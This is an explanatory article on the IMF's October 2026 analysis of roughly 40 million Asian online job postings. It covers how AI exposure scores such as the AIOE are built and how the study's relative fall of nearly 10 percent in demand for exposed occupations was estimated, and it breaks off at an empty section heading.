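# The IMF's October 2026 study of online job postings and AI's effect on hiring

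## What did the IMF publish, and which job postings did it count?

In October 2026 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) published an analysis of how artificial intelligence (AI) has affected hiring in Asia, based on about 40 million online job postings from 19 economies. Its economists found that employers' demand for workers in occupations highly exposed to AI had fallen by nearly 10 percent relative to less exposed occupations since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The gap opened in 2024 and 2025 and then stopped widening, although AI systems kept improving. Meanwhile, employers increasingly asked for people who can use AI or build things with it.

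The IMF calls an occupation exposed when AI can imitate many of the abilities the work requires. A high exposure score does not show whether AI helps the people in that occupation or replaces them. An online job posting is a vacancy that an employer, job board or aggregator (a site that copies listings from other sites) advertises on the internet. The IMF counted postings to measure hiring demand, the number of workers employers are looking for. Its 10 percent figure therefore describes advertisements and does not mean that a tenth of the jobs disappeared. The figure compares two groups of occupations, so it could arise even if both groups were growing.

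### The talk, the chapter and the blog post

The findings came out in two steps at the 2026 Annual Meetings of the IMF and the World Bank in Bangkok. Divya Kirti, a senior economist in the IMF's Asia and Pacific Department, presented them on 12 October in a talk titled "Labor Markets in Asia: Challenges and Opportunities in the Age of AI", according to Bangkokbiznews (2026), a Thai newspaper that reported on it the same day. Kirti compared occupations in which AI can do much of the work, such as programming, with occupations that depend on human relationships, such as looking after suppliers. Little changed at first after ChatGPT's release, but in 2024 and 2025 demand for programmers and similar workers fell by about 10 percent relative to the relationship-based occupations.

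The written version followed on Thursday 15 October in the IMF's *Regional Economic Outlook* for Asia and the Pacific, a regular survey of the region's growth and risks. Morningstar's *Asia's Uneven Economic Resilience Faces Stress Tests, IMF Says* (2026), a Dow Jones story, confirms the date. China Daily's *Asia-Pacific urged to ready workers for AI* (2026) reported that Krishna Srinivasan, director of the Asia and Pacific Department, spoke at the launch of "a negative effect" on hiring in more exposed jobs and said employer demand had fallen by 10 percent. Srinivasan added that the fall had stabilised even as AI grew more capable.

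Chapter 2 of the outlook, "Labor Markets in Asia: Challenges and Opportunities in the AI Era", contains the labour-market analysis and has almost the same title as Kirti's talk. The fullest description of it cited here is Lee (2026), *IMF 아시아 AI 일자리 보고서*, an article on the Korean site Prism Agenda. Lee also cites an IMF blog post of 15 October by Alasdair Scott and Srinivasan, "Asia's Economic Resilience Amid Uncertainty: Can it be Sustained?". The post covers the whole outlook, including growth forecasts, and briefly gives the IMF's interpretation of the hiring results, which is that AI is changing work more than it is eliminating it.

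Lee's description of the method mentions no larger, worldwide study behind the Asian chapter. He attributes the count of postings and the 10 percent figure to chapter 2 alone, and the only other IMF research he describes is a 2023 paper by Pizzinelli and colleagues, from which the chapter takes its exposure score. Lee's article is a commentary that includes his own views on Korean youth employment, so details that only he supplies deserve a little more caution than those that several reporters share.

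### Forty million postings or seven hundred million?

Within a week, news reports gave two very different figures for the number of postings in the data. Bangkokbiznews, reporting Kirti's talk, said the IMF was analysing 700 million. Reports based on the published outlook gave much smaller figures. Webindia123's *AI reshapes labour demand across Asia, posing challenges for job creation* (2026), a story from the Indian news agency ANI, gives approximately 40 million postings across 19 Asian economies. The Indian Malayalam-language newspaper Mathrubhumi (2026) reports more than four crore (40 million) in 19 Asian countries. Lee also gives about 40 million, and adds that the data are monthly and run to April 2026.

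The 700 million and 40 million figures need not conflict, because they belong to different results. Bangkokbiznews uses the 700 million figure for an analysis that sorts the AI skills employers ask for into three groups, ranging from general familiarity with AI to connecting it with a company's own data. It mentions the 10 percent fall earlier in the same report, without specifying a sample. ANI and Lee link the fall to the 40 million Asian postings.

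| Result | Postings behind it | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|
| Relative fall of nearly 10 percent since November 2022 | About 40 million, from 19 Asian economies | Lee; Webindia123 |
| Fall of about 10 percent | No sample named | Bangkokbiznews; China Daily |
| Three groups of AI skills | 700 million, region not stated | Bangkokbiznews |
| About 6 percent of firms ask for AI skills | Postings by firms in Asia | Lee; Webindia123 |

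The fall of nearly 10 percent is therefore a figure for Asia. None of these accounts shows that it is global or applies it to the 700 million postings.

*AI reshapes global labor market, opens new paths to entrepreneurship* (Liu, 2026), a feature for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, quotes Kirti on the 10 percent without naming a region. The preceding sentence cites a warning from Kristalina Georgieva, the IMF's managing director, that AI could affect around 40 percent of jobs worldwide, so a reader would naturally take both figures as global. Georgieva's figure is an estimate of how many existing jobs AI might affect over time, for better or worse, whereas Kirti's is a measured change in job advertisements.

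It is unclear how the 40 million postings relate to the 700 million. The larger collection may be worldwide, with the 19 Asian economies as one part of it. But 林 (2026), in *IMF談亞洲徵才*, a Chinese-language report on the talk, cites the IMF's own agenda, which describes a large body of Asian online vacancies. So the 700 million could also be unfiltered Asian postings, from which the economists kept only those with all the information the comparison needed. The only sample described alongside the 10 percent figure is the 40 million postings from 19 economies.

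Spread evenly over 19 economies and the 42 months from November 2022 to April 2026, 40 million postings come to about 50,000 per economy per month. The true average must be lower, since Lee describes how the two groups of occupations moved before ChatGPT, which means the series starts earlier. The economies range from low-income to advanced, and their numbers of postings surely differ a great deal. The IMF compares occupations within the same country, industry and month, so a comparison that rests on thousands of advertisements in a large market may rest on a handful in a small one. That is a reason to trust the regional average more than any figure for a single small country. Lee does not list the 19 economies, and notes that the chapter's text has no separate figure for South Korea.

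### How an advertisement becomes a data point

Neither Lee nor ANI names the company or agency that supplied the IMF's postings. *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (2026), published on the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's research blog, Liberty Street Economics, used American data from Lightcast, a large commercial supplier. Lightcast gathers listings from company career pages, national and local job boards, and aggregators. The reporting doesn't link Lightcast to the IMF's study, but anyone who builds this kind of collection faces much the same problems.

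Anyone compiling job postings from many websites has to remove duplicates, because one opening can appear several times. If a bank in Manila advertises for a data analyst on its own careers page and two job boards, and an aggregator copies the listing from one of the boards, a program that visits all these sites will collect four advertisements for one opening. Compilers usually identify duplicates by looking for the same employer, job title, place and wording within a span of some weeks. They can mistakenly merge two real openings for analysts at the same bank if the matching is too loose, or count one opening twice if the matching is too strict and a job board has shortened the text.

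A steady error of this sort would do little harm to a comparison over time, but a changing error would distort it. For example, if a new aggregator started copying technology jobs in 2023 and the matching missed the copies, demand for programmers would appear to rise even if no employer wanted more of them. If the duplicates were later removed, demand would appear to collapse.

Next, the compiler has to identify the occupation each posting advertises. Software uses the posting's title and text to assign it a code from a statistical office's standard list of occupations. Titles are hard to classify because an "executive" may be a director in one country and a junior salesperson in another, and a sample of 19 Asian economies will contain many languages. This step matters most for the IMF's purpose because the code determines whether a posting is counted among the more exposed or less exposed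 jobs. Random errors, such as coding programmers as drivers and vice versa, make the two groups look more alike than they are, so the measured gap between them will tend to be too small.

林 describes how one study from the region handled such text. *Skills That Pay*, a June 2026 working paper from the Asian Development Bank, which lends to governments there, used a sample of about 6 million postings from the job site Indeed. The postings came from Australia, India, South Korea, Malaysia, the Philippines and Singapore between January 2019 and December 2024. A large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, classified them, and two people checked a sample of the results. The IMF may well have classified its postings differently.

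The employer's name supplies two more labels, the firm and its industry. Recruitment agencies often advertise under their own names and withhold their clients' names, so a posting for a hospital accountant can end up in the recruitment industry. The date the advertisement first appeared gives the month. The IMF's records evidently include all of these labels, because its economists compared postings within an industry and month. They also calculated that about 6 percent of Asian firms ask for AI skills, which required knowing which firm had placed each posting.

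The websites covered also change over the years, as compilers add new ones and others close. Comparing occupations within one country and month deals with part of this problem. If a compiler adds an Indonesian job board in 2024 that raises every occupation's count by a fifth, the ratio between occupations more and less exposed to AI stays the same. A board that specialises in software jobs would still distort that ratio.

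### Postings, hires and jobs

A posting is an announced wish to hire. A hire happens when someone starts a job, and employment is the number of people who have jobs at a given moment. The arithmetic that connects hires with employment is simple:

*employment at the end of the year = employment at the start + hires − departures*

Departures include resignations, retirements and dismissals. Job postings affect employment only through hires, and the number of postings is loosely related to the number of hires.

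The number of job postings can differ from the number of hires. One advertisement may fill fifty places in a call centre, while another may stay online all year to collect applications without leading to a hire. Many hires need no advertisement because a manager promotes someone from inside or takes a colleague's recommendation. When many people are looking for work, an advertisement draws enough good applicants in a few days and the employer doesn't need to repeat it, so the count of postings can drop a little with no change in hiring.

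A high number of job postings can reflect strong demand, or it can reflect employers' failure to find the people they want. In Thailand, for example, Bangkok Bank (2026) reports that one platform, "Thai Mee Ngan Tham", had more than 300,000 vacancies in July 2026, while more than 25,000 university graduates were still looking for work. The bank suggests that graduates may lack the skills or experience employers need, and that location, wages, working conditions and expectations on both sides also get in the way.

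Employment can also fall while a firm advertises new jobs. Suppose an insurer dismisses twenty clerks and advertises for five people to supervise an AI system that handles claims. Once it fills those five jobs, it employs fifteen fewer people than before, but a count of postings shows only the five openings. This limits what the IMF's figure can show about replacement by AI, since a firm that replaces its existing staff may leave little sign of it in its advertisements.

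The effect on employment, though, would usually be smaller than the effect on postings, at least at first. For example, if an occupation has 1,000 workers, a tenth of whom leave each year, and every posting leads to exactly one hire, then 100 postings a year keep employment level. If postings fall by 10 percent, to 90 a year, and stay there, the occupation has 990 workers after one year, a loss of 1 percent. It has 981 after two years and about 959 after five, and keeps shrinking ever more slowly towards 900, where the 90 workers leaving each year would match the 90 hired.

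The numbers in this example are invented, and the IMF's 10 percent is a relative fall, so the example is not a forecast. It does show why the end of the gap's widening is less comforting than it sounds, because postings fell only once in the example, yet employment kept declining for years. Lee reports that the IMF's economists expect the effects to accumulate slowly because postings reflect only new recruitment. For the same reason, people trying to enter an exposed occupation are likely to feel a fall in postings first, while those who already have jobs in one may notice nothing.

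### What the postings leave out

A count of online postings misses jobs that aren't advertised online, which probably account for most hiring in much of Asia. Lee names informal employment, small workplaces and recruitment through acquaintances as the main gaps. Informal work is work without the contracts and protections of a regular job, such as street trading or day labour on a building site. It covered 68 percent of workers in the region in 2018, according to LIRNEasia's *The Evolving Future of Work in the Asian Region*. Rates were especially high in South and Southeast Asia, and informal work is generally more common among women, rural people and the less educated. The platform economy has added to it. A delivery company, for example, can sign up thousands of riders through its app without posting a vacancy for each one.

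The remaining postings represent only part of the labour market. According to 林, the Asian Development Bank's economists caution that online postings are more likely to cover formal, urban employers who are comfortable with digital tools. These employers are also likely to adopt AI early. A 10 percent relative fall in their postings could therefore be accurate for them but overstate the fall in hiring across the whole region.

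Online postings also cover the two groups that the IMF compares unevenly. Programmers, accountants and office clerks mostly work for employers who advertise online, so the data should capture the more exposed occupations fairly well. Less exposed occupations include many manual and face-to-face jobs, and much of that work is found by word of mouth. The postings for waiters or electricians that do appear online will come disproportionately from hotel chains and large contractors. The IMF is therefore comparing exposed jobs with an unrepresentative selection of less exposed ones.

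This could bias the result as well as narrow its scope. If restaurants and repair shops in a developing country used to hire through friends and relatives but started advertising online in 2024, postings for less exposed work would rise even though these businesses were hiring no more people than before. The exposed occupations, already online, would show no such increase and would seem to have fallen behind. Comparing occupations within the same country, industry and month would not fully remove the problem, because a single industry contains both kinds of job and they may move online at different speeds.

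There is some evidence against this worry. Lee reports that postings for the two groups moved almost together until November 2022. If ads for manual jobs had been slowly moving online, the two groups should have diverged in those years too, unless the move sped up later. This check is less useful in countries where online recruitment is new, because they have few earlier postings to compare.

All of these difficulties are worst in poorer economies, where informal work is more common and fewer employers recruit through websites. The same number of postings there represents a smaller and less typical part of the workforce. A small rich city can easily produce more postings than a country with many times its workers. If the IMF pooled the postings without adjusting for these differences, the regional average would lean towards the countries where employers advertise online.

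Lee also points out that AI's effect on postings still looks small in low-income Asia, and that it is hard to tell whether this is because AI has spread less there or because the data miss more. Another possible reason, suggested by ANI's story, is that many workers in India and other emerging economies are in agriculture and other less exposed sectors. If that is the main reason, the small effect is real, at least for now. But if the main reason is thin data, hiring for exposed jobs may already have weakened in places where the count would miss it. Household surveys could help separate these cases, because interviewers ask people directly whether they work and at what, including in jobs never advertised online. These surveys tend to come out later and less often than postings data, which is a large part of why economists turned to postings.

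## How is an occupation judged to be exposed to AI?

To compare hiring in more and less exposed occupations, the IMF's economists used a score from an IMF working paper, Pizzinelli, Panton and colleagues' *Labor Market Exposure to AI* (2023). The paper gives each occupation two scores. The plain score measures how far AI overlaps with the abilities a job needs. The adjusted score lowers the plain score for jobs in which AI seems more likely to assist people than to replace them. The choice between them matters because managers rank near the top on the plain score but lower on the adjusted one.

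### Matching AI to human abilities

The plain score is the AI Occupational Exposure index (AIOE), which Felten, Raj and Seamans published in 2021. They built it on O*NET, a database started by the US Department of Labor in 1998 that uses survey answers to describe nearly 1,000 occupations. O*NET rates each occupation on 52 abilities, such as oral comprehension and inductive reasoning. Felten, Raj and Seamans used crowd-sourced answers to score how closely each ability relates to each of ten AI applications, including image recognition, translation and text creation. Oral comprehension, for example, scores 0.89 with translation and 0.37 with image recognition. An ability's exposure to AI is the sum of its ten scores.

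An occupation's score is then the average exposure of its abilities, with more weight on the abilities that matter most in the job:

*AIOEᵢ = Σⱼ (Aⱼ × Lⱼᵢ × Iⱼᵢ) ÷ Σⱼ (Lⱼᵢ × Iⱼᵢ)*

Here *i* is the occupation, *j* is one of the 52 abilities, and Σⱼ means the sum over all of them. *Aⱼ* is the exposure of ability *j*, *Lⱼᵢ* is how common the ability is in the occupation (its prevalence), and *Iⱼᵢ* is how crucial it is to the work (its importance). The formula divides by the sum of the weights, so an occupation doesn't score higher just for requiring many abilities.

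The formula does not include the price of AI, the quality of its work or whether any employer has bought it. It also does not distinguish between AI that helps workers and AI that replaces them. Pizzinelli and colleagues explain that such measures deliberately leave this question open because nobody knows how the technology will develop. The scores only rank occupations against each other, so a score has no meaning on its own.

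### Which jobs AI is likelier to assist

Lawyers and telemarketers have similar AIOE scores. But telemarketers spend much of their time describing products and recording customers' details, which AI could easily take over, while lawyers may be able to use AI to get more done. To distinguish such cases, Pizzinelli and colleagues built an index of potential complementarity, written θ (theta), from O*NET's descriptions of working conditions.

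The measure of complementarity uses 11 of O*NET's 57 "work contexts" and the amount of education and training an occupation requires. Complementarity is higher when a job involves talking to people face to face, bearing responsibility for outcomes or for others' health, working outdoors or physically close to people, making frequent decisions with serious consequences, or doing unstructured work that machines have not yet automated. It also rises with the length of training. These features matter for different reasons. Society is less likely to leave work to AI unsupervised when a mistake can kill someone, as in flying an aircraft or diagnosing a disease. Replacing a construction worker would take costly robots as well as software. Long training also leaves more room to teach people in a profession how to use AI.

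Each work context has a value from 0 to 100, and the five levels of training become 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. The economists sorted these twelve items into six components, averaged the items within each component, averaged the six results and divided by 100. Hand cutters and trimmers have the lowest complementarity, at 0.31, and oral and maxillofacial surgeons the highest, at 0.78. The median is 0.58. The adjusted score is:

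*C-AIOEᵢ = AIOEᵢ × (1 − (θᵢ − θₘᵢₙ))*

*θₘᵢₙ* is the lowest complementarity of any occupation, 0.31. Hand cutters have this value, so they keep their full exposure score. An occupation with median complementarity keeps 73 percent of its score, and the surgeons keep 53 percent, so even the highest complementarity removes less than half of the score.

The adjustment changes the ranking. Managers are about as exposed as clerical workers on the plain score, but managers and professionals drop after the adjustment, and clerical workers then have the highest exposure of any broad group. Agricultural workers rank fairly low on both scores.

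The adjustment depends on the economists' judgement about which features of a job matter, and on giving the six components equal weight. They recalculated the index six times, leaving out a different component each time, and found that no single one dominated it. This test can't show whether face-to-face work or heavy responsibility protects a job. *Bridging Skill Gaps for the Future*, another IMF study (Jaumotte, Kim and colleagues, 2026), provides some evidence on that point. It found that employment in occupations with high exposure and low complementarity was 3.6 percent lower in regions where employers asked more for AI skills than in other regions, five years after those skills first appeared. The regions may differ in other ways too, but the result is consistent with complementarity protecting jobs.

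High complementarity describes an occupation as a whole, so it doesn't protect every worker in it. A lawyer who can't work with AI may lose work to one who can, even if demand for lawyers grows.

### A programmer and a manager of supplier relationships

A simplified calculation shows how the scores can diverge for the two kinds of work that Kirti contrasted in Bangkok. All its numbers are invented except the published minimum and median of θ.

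Suppose there were only three abilities, with exposures of 6 for inductive reasoning, 5 for oral comprehension and 2 for finger dexterity. Multiplying prevalence by importance gives the programmer weights of 20, 8 and 2 on these abilities, and the manager weights of 12, 16 and 2. Their plain scores are:

*Programmer: (6 × 20 + 5 × 8 + 2 × 2) ÷ 30 = 5.5*

*Manager: (6 × 12 + 5 × 16 + 2 × 2) ÷ 30 = 5.2*

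The two are nearly level, because both jobs consist largely of reasoning and language. The working conditions separate them:

| Component of complementarity (invented scores) | Programmer | Supplier manager |
|---|---|---|
| Communication: face-to-face contact, public speaking | 50 | 80 |
| Responsibility: for outcomes, for others' health | 40 | 65 |
| Physical conditions: outdoor work, closeness to others | 25 | 35 |
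| Criticality: cost of errors, freedom and frequency of decisions | 50 | 70 |
| Routine: low automation, unstructured work | 55 | 60 |
| Skills: education and training required | 80 | 80 |
| **θ (average ÷ 100)** | **0.50** | **0.65** |

The programmer's adjusted score is 5.5 × (1 − 0.19), or about 4.4, and the manager's is 5.2 × (1 − 0.34), or about 3.4. The adjustment widens the gap between them from 5 percent to 29 percent. A hypothetical middling occupation with a plain score of 5 and the median complementarity of 0.58 would have an adjusted score of 3.65. Both jobs are more exposed than this occupation on the plain measure, but only the programmer's is more exposed on the adjusted measure.

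The published accounts don't establish which score the IMF used in October. Lee describes a measure of how far AI can imitate the abilities a job requires, which is the plain AIOE, and he doesn't mention an adjustment for complementarity. Liu reports that Kirti spoke of jobs where AI is "more useful", which also fits the plain score better, since jobs with a high adjusted score are those that AI is more likely to replace.

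Kirti's example suggests the opposite. Managers as a group score high on the plain measure, so someone who manages suppliers would probably be grouped with the programmers. Personal contact counts in an occupation's favour only through complementarity. But he was explaining a statistical result to a conference audience, and may just have picked a contrast that was easy to grasp.

On balance, the study seems more likely to have used the plain score. Its use of the 2023 paper is also consistent with either score. Pizzinelli and colleagues introduced the adjusted score in that paper, but they also converted the plain score from American occupation codes to the international ones, which would be useful for studying 19 Asian economies.

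If the IMF did use the unadjusted score, the more exposed group contains both lawyers and telemarketers, and the relative fall of nearly 10 percent is an average that could combine a steep drop for clerks with little change for managers. If it used the adjusted score, many of the professionals who are better shielded from replacement rank lower, and the result mainly concerns jobs at greater risk.

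### Scoring tasks, or observing what people use AI for

Other researchers start from tasks instead of abilities. Eloundou and colleagues (2023) count a task as exposed if access to a large language model would cut the time a person needs for it by at least half. A researcher can then score an occupation by the share of its tasks that are exposed. Tasks are closer than abilities to what workers do each day, and someone who knows the job can check each rating. Like the AIOE, though, this method doesn't distinguish helping workers from replacing them, since an employer could use the saved time to get more done or to employ fewer people.

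Gmyrek and colleagues (2023) tried to draw that distinction from the tasks in each occupation. They scored how far AI could automate each task, then looked at the average and spread of the scores. If nearly all the tasks score high, they class the occupation as one AI could automate. If the average is low but a few tasks score high, they class it as one AI could augment, because a person would still do most of the work. *Disruption without Dividend* (2026), a working paper from the International Labour Organization, also separates automation from augmentation. Based only on the mix of occupations, it estimates that developing economies are less exposed to automation than advanced ones but have roughly the same potential for augmentation.

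A third approach is to observe what people use AI for. Fan and Nguyen (2026), in *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution*, used the Anthropic Economic Index, in which the AI company Anthropic publishes data on the use of its Claude models. From five waves of these data, running from January 2025 to February 2026, they estimated the value of the time AI saves and measured how concentrated that value is across occupations. In developing economies their concentration index is close to 1, meaning nearly all the value arises in a small group of professionals. The average in high-income countries is 0.4 to 0.5.

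An accounts clerk at a small wholesaler in a low-income Asian country would get very different scores under these methods. The AIOE places clerical workers in general among the more exposed occupations, and it gives this clerk the same score as an accounts clerk in Chicago. A task-based score would depend on how the wholesaler keeps its books. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the clerk has ten main tasks. If the clerk works on a computer, a language model might halve the time for seven of them. If the firm keeps paper ledgers and the clerk spends much of the day counting stock and carrying cash to the bank, it might halve the time for only three. A usage-based score would probably put the clerk among the least exposed workers, because hardly anyone in such a job there uses AI yet.

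The AIOE is based on American descriptions of jobs, which is a problem for a study of 19 economies at very different levels of income. *Workers' exposure to AI across development stages* (2025), which allows for differences in what people do within the same occupation, estimates that workers in low-income countries are about 0.8 US standard deviations less exposed than those in high-income countries. Most of that difference is within occupations, so a score that is the same for every country can't capture it.

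Pizzinelli and colleagues defend the common score by arguing that an occupation's essential activities are much the same everywhere. They add that where equipment differs greatly, the occupation code usually differs too. For example, a worker in a factory with hardly any machinery counts as a manufacturing labourer, not a machine operator. The argument is less convincing for office work, where a clerk with a ledger and a clerk with accounting software may well have the same code. If the IMF placed many clerks who use ledgers in the more exposed group, its estimate for poorer countries would be too small. The problem is milder for a study of online postings than for one of all workers, because employers who advertise online are more likely to have office computers.

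Observed use poses a different problem for a study of hiring, because heavy use could be a result of weak hiring as well as a cause. A firm that fails to recruit programmers, for example, may use AI to cover the gap. Felten and his co-authors published their index before ChatGPT's release, so nothing employers did afterwards could have influenced it. Anthropic's data also cover only the users of one company's models, who may do different work from people who use ChatGPT or a Chinese system.

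### Scores that predate today's AI agents

The age of the AIOE is also its most obvious weakness. Felten and his co-authors designed it for "narrow" AI, software that finds patterns in data and makes predictions. Pizzinelli and colleagues consider this definition broad enough to include language models and image generators, but not systems that think and act autonomously, or AI combined with robots. AI agents, which carry out long series of steps with little supervision, now handle tasks that take a person a whole day. Rescoring occupations in 2026 might well produce a different ranking.

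The complementarity adjustment will probably become outdated sooner than the plain score, because it depends on what people are willing to delegate to AI. Pizzinelli and colleagues wrote that as AI becomes more precise and people trust it more, it may take over work even in occupations with heavy responsibility and long training, which may make their adjustment less applicable.

The old scores can still be used to compare more and less exposed occupations as long as the ranking of occupations is roughly stable. If agents doubled the exposure of every occupation, no occupation would change groups. Uneven progress matters only if it moves an occupation from one group to the other. Agents have become very good at programming, but programmers who were already in the more exposed group stay there.

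Some evidence supports this defence. Pizzinelli and colleagues found that the AIOE correlates positively with a later version by Felten and his co-authors that covers only language models, and with a 2020 measure by Webb, who compared the text of AI patents with descriptions of occupations' tasks. It correlated negatively only with a measure by Briggs and Kodnani. Pizzinelli and colleagues had to reconstruct that measure from its published description, without the original data, and they advise caution about the result. But all these measures date from 2023 or earlier, so their agreement doesn't show that the ranking still holds now that capable AI agents exist.

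Random errors in the ranking, like random errors in coding the postings, would only shrink the measured gap. A systematic error could be more misleading, because an outdated score could make a decline appear to have stopped when it had spread. Suppose dispatchers at trucking companies scored low in 2021, AI agents later became able to do much of their work, and employers then advertised for fewer of them. The dispatchers would be in the less exposed group, so the drop in their postings would narrow the gap just as AI was reaching more jobs. The IMF's economists could test for this by repeating the comparison with newer scores, but Lee reports no such test.

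### What the 40 percent counts

The IMF's best-known estimate about AI and work, that AI will affect almost 40 percent of jobs worldwide, comes from the same kind of measure. It appears in *Gen-AI*, a 2024 IMF staff note by Cazzaniga, Jaumotte and colleagues. *AI to impact 60 pct of advanced economy jobs*, a report in the Philippine newspaper Daily Guardian, gives the share as 60 percent in advanced economies, 40 percent in emerging markets and 26 percent in low-income countries.

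These are counts of people in occupations with high exposure scores, according to slides by IMF staff. The method in the 2023 working paper is to score every occupation, draw a line at the median, and use labour-force surveys to find the share of workers in occupations above it. The slides mark the same medians.

Half of all occupations therefore count as highly exposed however capable AI is, and the count would not change even if AI improved enough to double every score. The share of workers in those occupations differs between countries because the mix of jobs differs. In India, where agriculture employs a large part of the workforce, Pizzinelli and colleagues found 26 percent of workers in high-exposure occupations, and slightly more than half of those workers were in jobs with high complementarity. *How Artificial Intelligence Will Affect Asia's Economies* (Hennig and Khan, 2025) puts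 the exposed share at about half of all jobs in the region's advanced economies and a quarter in its other economies.

The global figure of 40 percent also depends on the cutoff the economists choose. If the cutoff is the 80th percentile of occupations instead of the median, the share of workers above it is about 40 percent in the United Kingdom, almost 30 percent in the United States, and under 15 percent in Brazil, Colombia and South Africa. Pizzinelli and colleagues warn that the index isn't suited to measuring how many workers are exposed in absolute terms. It is safer to read the global 40 percent as the share of workers in the more exposed half of occupations.

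The figure combines very different outcomes, so it is not a forecast of job losses. Georgieva said in Bangkok that AI could augment, downgrade or eliminate the affected jobs, according to Liu. The 2024 note projected that about half of them would be harmed and the rest would benefit from higher productivity, according to the Daily Guardian. Neither statement gives a date or probability for the loss of any particular job.

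## What does a fall of nearly 10 percent mean, and how was it estimated?

Once they had scored occupations for exposure, the IMF's economists compared how demand for them changed after ChatGPT's release. In the 40 million postings from 19 Asian economies, postings for more exposed occupations ended up nearly 10 percent lower than if they had kept pace with postings for less exposed ones. Two invented examples, one with falling demand and one with rising demand, give the same relative decline:

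| | Postings before | Postings after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Shrinking market:** more exposed | 1,000 | 810 | −19% |
| **Shrinking market:** less exposed | 1,000 | 900 | −10% |
| **Growing market:** more exposed | 1,000 | 1,080 | +8% |
| **Growing market:** less exposed | 1,000 | 1,200 | +20% |

In the shrinking market, the more exposed occupations would have had 900 postings if they had kept pace, but they had 810. In the growing market, they would have had 1,200 but had 1,080. Both are relative declines of 10 percent, because 810 ÷ 900 and 1,080 ÷ 1,200 both equal 0.90. The relative decline is based on a ratio, so subtracting one percentage change from the other would give different answers, 9 points in the shrinking market and 12 in the growing one.

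Total postings fall by 14.5 percent in the shrinking market, from 2,000 to 1,710, and rise by 14 percent in the growing market, from 2,000 to 2,280. The published accounts don't give the change in each group separately, so the exposed occupations in Asia could resemble either example.

### Difference-in-differences

Economists call this method difference-in-differences. They measure how much one group changed between two periods and subtract the change in a comparison group. They use the comparison group to estimate how the first group would have changed anyway. In the shrinking market, someone who looked only at the exposed occupations might blame AI for the whole 19 percent fall, although other jobs also lost a tenth of their postings. In the growing market, the same person would see no harm.

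The method depends on the assumption that, without AI, postings for both groups would have changed in the same proportion, even if the groups started at different levels. Nobody can check this assumption directly.

The estimate also depends on whether AI changes hiring in the comparison group. Suppose the exposed jobs and the comparison group each start with 1,000 postings, and employers then stop advertising 50 programming jobs and use the money to advertise 50 sales jobs. There are now 950 postings for exposed jobs and 1,050 for the others. The relative decline is 9.5 percent, though the total hasn't changed, and about half of the gap comes from the extra sales jobs. If AI instead reduces hiring in both groups, the comparison captures only the additional loss among the more exposed jobs.

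### What the controls remove

According to Lee, the IMF compared occupations within the same country, industry and month, and controlled separately for how easily people can do a job from home. For example, it would compare postings for software developers and security guards at Indian banks in March 2025.

Comparing within a country removes whatever affects all its employers alike, such as a recession, but not national changes that affect some occupations more than others. A higher minimum wage, for instance, could make banks advertise for fewer guards while leaving their demand for developers unchanged, and the gap between the two would narrow for a reason unrelated to AI.

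The industry control matters because exposed workers are concentrated in certain industries. If software companies had a bad year and cut hiring for every job, a comparison across the whole economy would show a fall in demand for programmers that could be mistaken for an effect of AI. Within the software industry, postings for programmers would fall alongside those for receptionists and drivers, so the slump would cancel out. The control doesn't correct for cases where software companies cut programmers first and keep their sales staff, for whatever reason.

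This control can also remove part of AI's effect. If customers of translation agencies switch to AI, the agencies will need fewer translators, but also fewer receptionists and couriers. A comparison within the industry captures only the extra fall for translators and leaves out the fall shared by all jobs at the agencies. This is one reason the true effect on exposed occupations could be larger than 10 percent.

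Comparing jobs within the same country and month removes seasonal swings they share, such as the lull around Lunar New Year, even though holidays differ between countries. It doesn't remove seasonal patterns specific to certain occupations. If banks recruit trainee analysts every spring and guards all year round, the gap between the two will change with the seasons, and only a comparison over several years will show whether it has widened.

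The study controls for whether a job can be done from home. Many jobs exposed to AI are computer jobs that can be, and demand for them may have shifted for reasons unrelated to AI, as employers embraced remote work during the pandemic and later called staff back to the office. The control lets demand for occupations suited to home working follow its own path over time. The AI estimate then comes from comparing occupations that are equally suited to home working but differ in their exposure to AI.

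There may be few of those. The more the two characteristics overlap, the harder it is to separate their effects and the less certain the estimate. The control could also hide some of AI's effect, since employers may find it easiest to use AI for work that people already receive and deliver by computer.

These controls would not account for any other factor that began to reduce hiring in exposed occupations across many industries in 2024, such as high interest rates that led firms to postpone office projects.

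### The comparison as an equation

The published accounts don't reproduce the IMF's equation. The following is a reconstruction, a standard form that fits Lee's description, and the IMF's own version may differ:

*ln(Pᵢₖₛₜ) = aᵢₖₛ + bₖₛₜ + β(Eᵢ × Afterₜ) + gₜWᵢ + eᵢₖₛₜ*

- *Pᵢₖₛₜ* is the number of postings for occupation *i* in country *k*, industry *s* and month *t*, and *ln* is the natural logarithm.
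- *aᵢₖₛ* is the usual level of postings for that occupation in that country and industry. It allows for the fact that a bank may always advertise for more developers than guards.
- *bₖₛₜ* covers everything that affects all occupations in one country and industry equally in a given month.
- *Eᵢ* is the occupation's exposure to AI. It can be the score itself, or simply 1 for a more exposed occupation and 0 for a less exposed one.
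- *Afterₜ* is 0 until November 2022 and 1 from December 2022.
- *β* (beta) is the result the economists are looking for, the extra change in postings for exposed occupations after ChatGPT's release.
- *Wᵢ* measures how easily people can do the job from home, and *gₜ* lets its influence differ from month to month.
- *eᵢₖₛₜ* is whatever the other terms leave unexplained.

A computer finds the values of *a*, *b*, *β* and *g* that fit the observed postings most closely. Economists use logarithms here because they turn ratios into differences. In the shrinking market, the logarithm of postings changes by −0.211 for the more exposed group and −0.105 for the less exposed group, so *β* is about −0.105. In the growing market the changes are 0.077 and 0.182, and *β* is again −0.105. To turn this coefficient into a percentage:

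*percentage change = 100 × (eᵝ − 1)*

Here *e* is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718, not the unexplained remainder in the equation above. A *β* of −0.105 gives a fall of 10 percent. A *β* of −0.10 gives a fall of 9.5 percent, which would fit the phrase "nearly 10 percent" well. The coefficient and the percentage are almost the same for small changes, but the gap widens as the changes grow. For example, a *β* of −0.50 gives a fall of 39 percent.

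Zero has no logarithm, which is a problem because detailed job data contain many zeros. The international list of occupations has 436 entries at its finest level, so with 20 industries there are 8,720 combinations for each country and month. If an economy had 50,000 postings a month, the average combination would have fewer than six, and many would have none. Economists who drop the empty combinations lose the cases in which employers stopped advertising altogether, which can make a decline look too small. They can avoid this with a Poisson regression, a method designed for counts, which accepts zeros and gives a coefficient that converts to a percentage in the same way. Grouping occupations more broadly also leaves fewer zeros. Lee doesn't describe how the IMF handled the problem.

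### Who counts as "more exposed"?

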